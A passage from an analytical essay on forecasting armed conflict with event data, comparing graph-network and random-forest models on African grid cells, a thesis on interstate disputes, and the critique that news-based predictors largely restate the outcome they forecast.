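I would put more weight on the ordinary curve because it doesn't assume a particular shape, and four wars are too few to confirm one. But a lead that depends on which curve is used is too small to settle whether theory helps. The dispute is also mainly about how to select predictors, and selecting them by theory could work better than selecting them carelessly even if event records added nothing to a good structural model.

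### A graph network over a map of Africa

*Conflict Forecasting with Event Data and Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* makes the comparison more directly by running each method with and without event records. The task, taken from a VIEWS contest, was to predict changes in deaths from conflicts involving a state, for each month and each cell of a grid covering Africa, with cells half a degree (about 55 kilometres) wide. The researchers added monthly ICEWS counts for the 20 top-level CAMEO categories to 48 variables from the VIEWS benchmark.

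Like RE-GCN, the network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, but here the nodes are map cells, each linked to the eight around it. Away from the coast, the cell and its eight neighbours each get a weight of 1/9. If one neighbour had nine fights last month and the other cells had none, the average is 1, so violence nearby raises the value for a quiet cell. Other layers combine neighbouring months in a similar way. The model stacks three such blocks, so a cell's forecast can use information from up to three cells away. It uses 54 months of history to predict the next six.

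The researchers trained the models on data from 2000 to 2016, validated them on data from 2017 and tested them on data from January 2018 to August 2020. The table shows the squared error, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the six forecast distances. The two graph networks differ in how they handle time.

| Model | Without ICEWS | With ICEWS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (the benchmark) | 2.95 | 2.90 | −2% |
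| Graph network with recurrent layers | 2.77 | 2.50 | −10% |
| Graph network with convolutions over time | 2.46 | 2.36 | −4% |

Event records reduced the average error in all three models. In the best model, a graph network, they reduced the error at four distances and increased it at two. Replacing the benchmark with this network reduced the error by 16% even without the ICEWS event records, so the method mattered more than the records. It is unclear how much of the 16% comes from the links between cells, because the graph networks also process time differently from a random forest. Testing the same network without the links would show this. The links also represent distance on a map, so the result doesn't show whether a network built from countries' dealings with each other would help.

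The other score, the CRPS, has a more serious problem. The study treats higher values as better, but lower values are better under both the standard definition and the study's own formula. If lower is better, the benchmark beat every version of the graph network at five of the six distances. Until someone resolves this, the improvement holds only for squared error. The published scores also don't include a forecast of no change, which beat most entries in that contest.

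The researchers also submitted forecasts in advance for October 2020 to March 2021. They expected violence mainly in established war zones: around Lake Chad, in South Sudan and southern Sudan, in southern Somalia and its borderlands, and in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. They did not include Ethiopia's Tigray region, where war began in November 2020. The model could predict that extreme violence would subside, but it never predicted a sudden major war. The largest increase it forecast for any cell in any month was 0.862, while the largest decrease was over 5. If the scale is the natural logarithm of deaths plus one, as is usual, that increase means a little more than doubling, and that decrease means a fall of more than 99%.

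### Disputes between states

Most of the violence in these studies occurs within countries. *Catching the trigger?* (Herlé, 2023), a master's thesis written with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, tests event records as predictors of disputes between states. The disputes come from the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, and each observation is a pair of countries in one month from 1995 to 2014. Eleven structural predictors describe features such as borders, alliances, rivalries and nuclear weapons. Another 268 predictors each count one type of ICEWS event between the two countries in the previous month.

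The full data contain about 4.17 million such months. Only 4,896 had a dispute, and a dispute began in only 833, or about one in 5,000. Herlé kept nearly all the dispute months and an equal number of peaceful ones, then put a random two-thirds in the training set. Months from the same dispute could therefore be in both the training and test data.

This made it easy to predict whether a dispute was going on. A random forest with event counts missed only 46 of 1,616 dispute months, and one without them did about as well overall. But most randomly chosen pairs of countries hardly interact. In the balanced sample, 88% of the dispute months followed a month with at least one recorded event, friendly or hostile, compared with 9% of the peaceful months. Predicting a dispute after every month with such an event would have been right about 90% of the time. In the full data, where some 400,000 months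 have such events, about 1% of the rule's dispute predictions would be right.

New disputes were much harder to predict.

| Predicting new disputes | Structural predictors only, random forest | With event counts, random forest | With event counts, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| Average precision | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.255 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.678 | 0.748 | 0.784 |

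F2 combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold, here 0.5, and gives recall more weight. XGBoost, a boosted tree model, missed 238 of 268 new disputes, and about half of its warnings were correct. Herlé concludes that event counts don't improve the forecasts. The table supports this for F2, but not for the area under the ROC curve or average precision, which cover every threshold. With the same method, adding event counts raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.678 to 0.748. The counts seem to have helped the forest rank the country pairs while leaving fewer of them above 0.5. A lower threshold might have reversed the conclusion, although the difference in average precision is small and comes from a single split.

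None of these models could work as a warning system. XGBoost raised roughly 30 false alarms in the test, and each peaceful month in the sample represents about 856 in the full data. If even one of the false alarms was a peaceful month, the same error rate in the full data would produce more than 850 false alarms for 30 correct warnings, a precision of about 3%.

Herlé's models treat each pair of countries separately and can't distinguish an isolated clash from part of a world war. The best evidence that network structure helps forecast interstate conflict remains Cranmer and Desmarais's study of yearly data, in which the network of past conflicts predicted new ones better than trade, alliances and democracy did. But that network also contains each pair's history of fighting, which may explain much of its success.

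Models of this kind can't forecast some wars. Herlé gives the example of a model built while the Soviet Union existed, which couldn't have forecast a war between Russia and Ukraine because it treated them as one country. Governments also have reasons to be unpredictable, and may change their plans in response to a published forecast.

### Is news of fighting already the outcome?

Ward and colleagues called prediction a gold standard for models of conflict. Jäger (2016), in *Not a new gold standard*, replies that their success came from turning a difficult question into an easy one. Predictors that count newspaper reports of tensions, fights and killings are variations of the outcome the model is supposed to predict, so it is unsurprising that wars are more likely where journalists are already reporting violence. Jäger adds that a simple Google News search, run shortly before a conflict is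 coded as a war, "predicts" wars between states about as well.

The definitions of war partly support this objection. Researchers typically count an internal conflict as a civil war once it has killed 1,000 people. Suppose fighting kills 900 people by the end of March and another 150 in April. By this definition the war begins in April, and a model that receives March's news will predict it easily, but a newspaper reader could do the same. The African study also supports the objection. When the researchers removed groups of predictors one at a time, past violence and instability mattered most, and the ICEWS counts came second only after that group was removed, as one would expect if event records partly duplicate the history of violence.

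The 2011 results suggest that new civil wars are not easy to predict, even with news data. Journalists reported killings in Libya in February, but the model still put the chance of a civil war there at 0.4% in both March and April. Its overall score was high more because existing wars continued than because it predicted new ones.

The Google search is also less impressive than it sounds if it starts from wars known to have happened. Finding hostile news before each of those wars shows high recall. Measuring precision would require running the same search every month for all 17,391 pairs of countries in Herlé's data and counting how often no war followed hostile news.

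A defender of these models can also accept that they explain nothing and still want the warnings. An aid agency deciding where to store food needs enough time to act, but it doesn't need to know why a war will break out. A model that uses March's events to forecast April can't issue its warning before 1 April, and if the fighting escalates on the 3rd, the agency has two days. The earlier ICEWS models allowed more time because their inputs were at least three months old. The forecast also has to give the agency information it couldn't get from a count of last month's reported deaths.

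Recent projects therefore concentrate on places that are still peaceful. Seimon and Mueller, in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, use the topics of news articles to predict sudden outbreaks of violence in peaceful countries, and publish monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, use monthly data on civic life to forecast new crises. They note that new crises are harder to predict than the continuation of existing ones, and that few other measures change quickly enough to capture a deteriorating situation.

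For relations between countries, a similar test would use only pairs with no reported threats or violence in the past year. That would remove the overlap Jäger objects to. Researchers could then compare three forecasts of new disputes: one from structural facts alone, one that adds the pair's own recent dealings, and one that also adds each country's dealings with third countries. The difference in accuracy between the last two forecasts would measure what the network contributes. These pairs would have very few new disputes, so the test would need decades of data or a lower threshold for what counts as a dispute.
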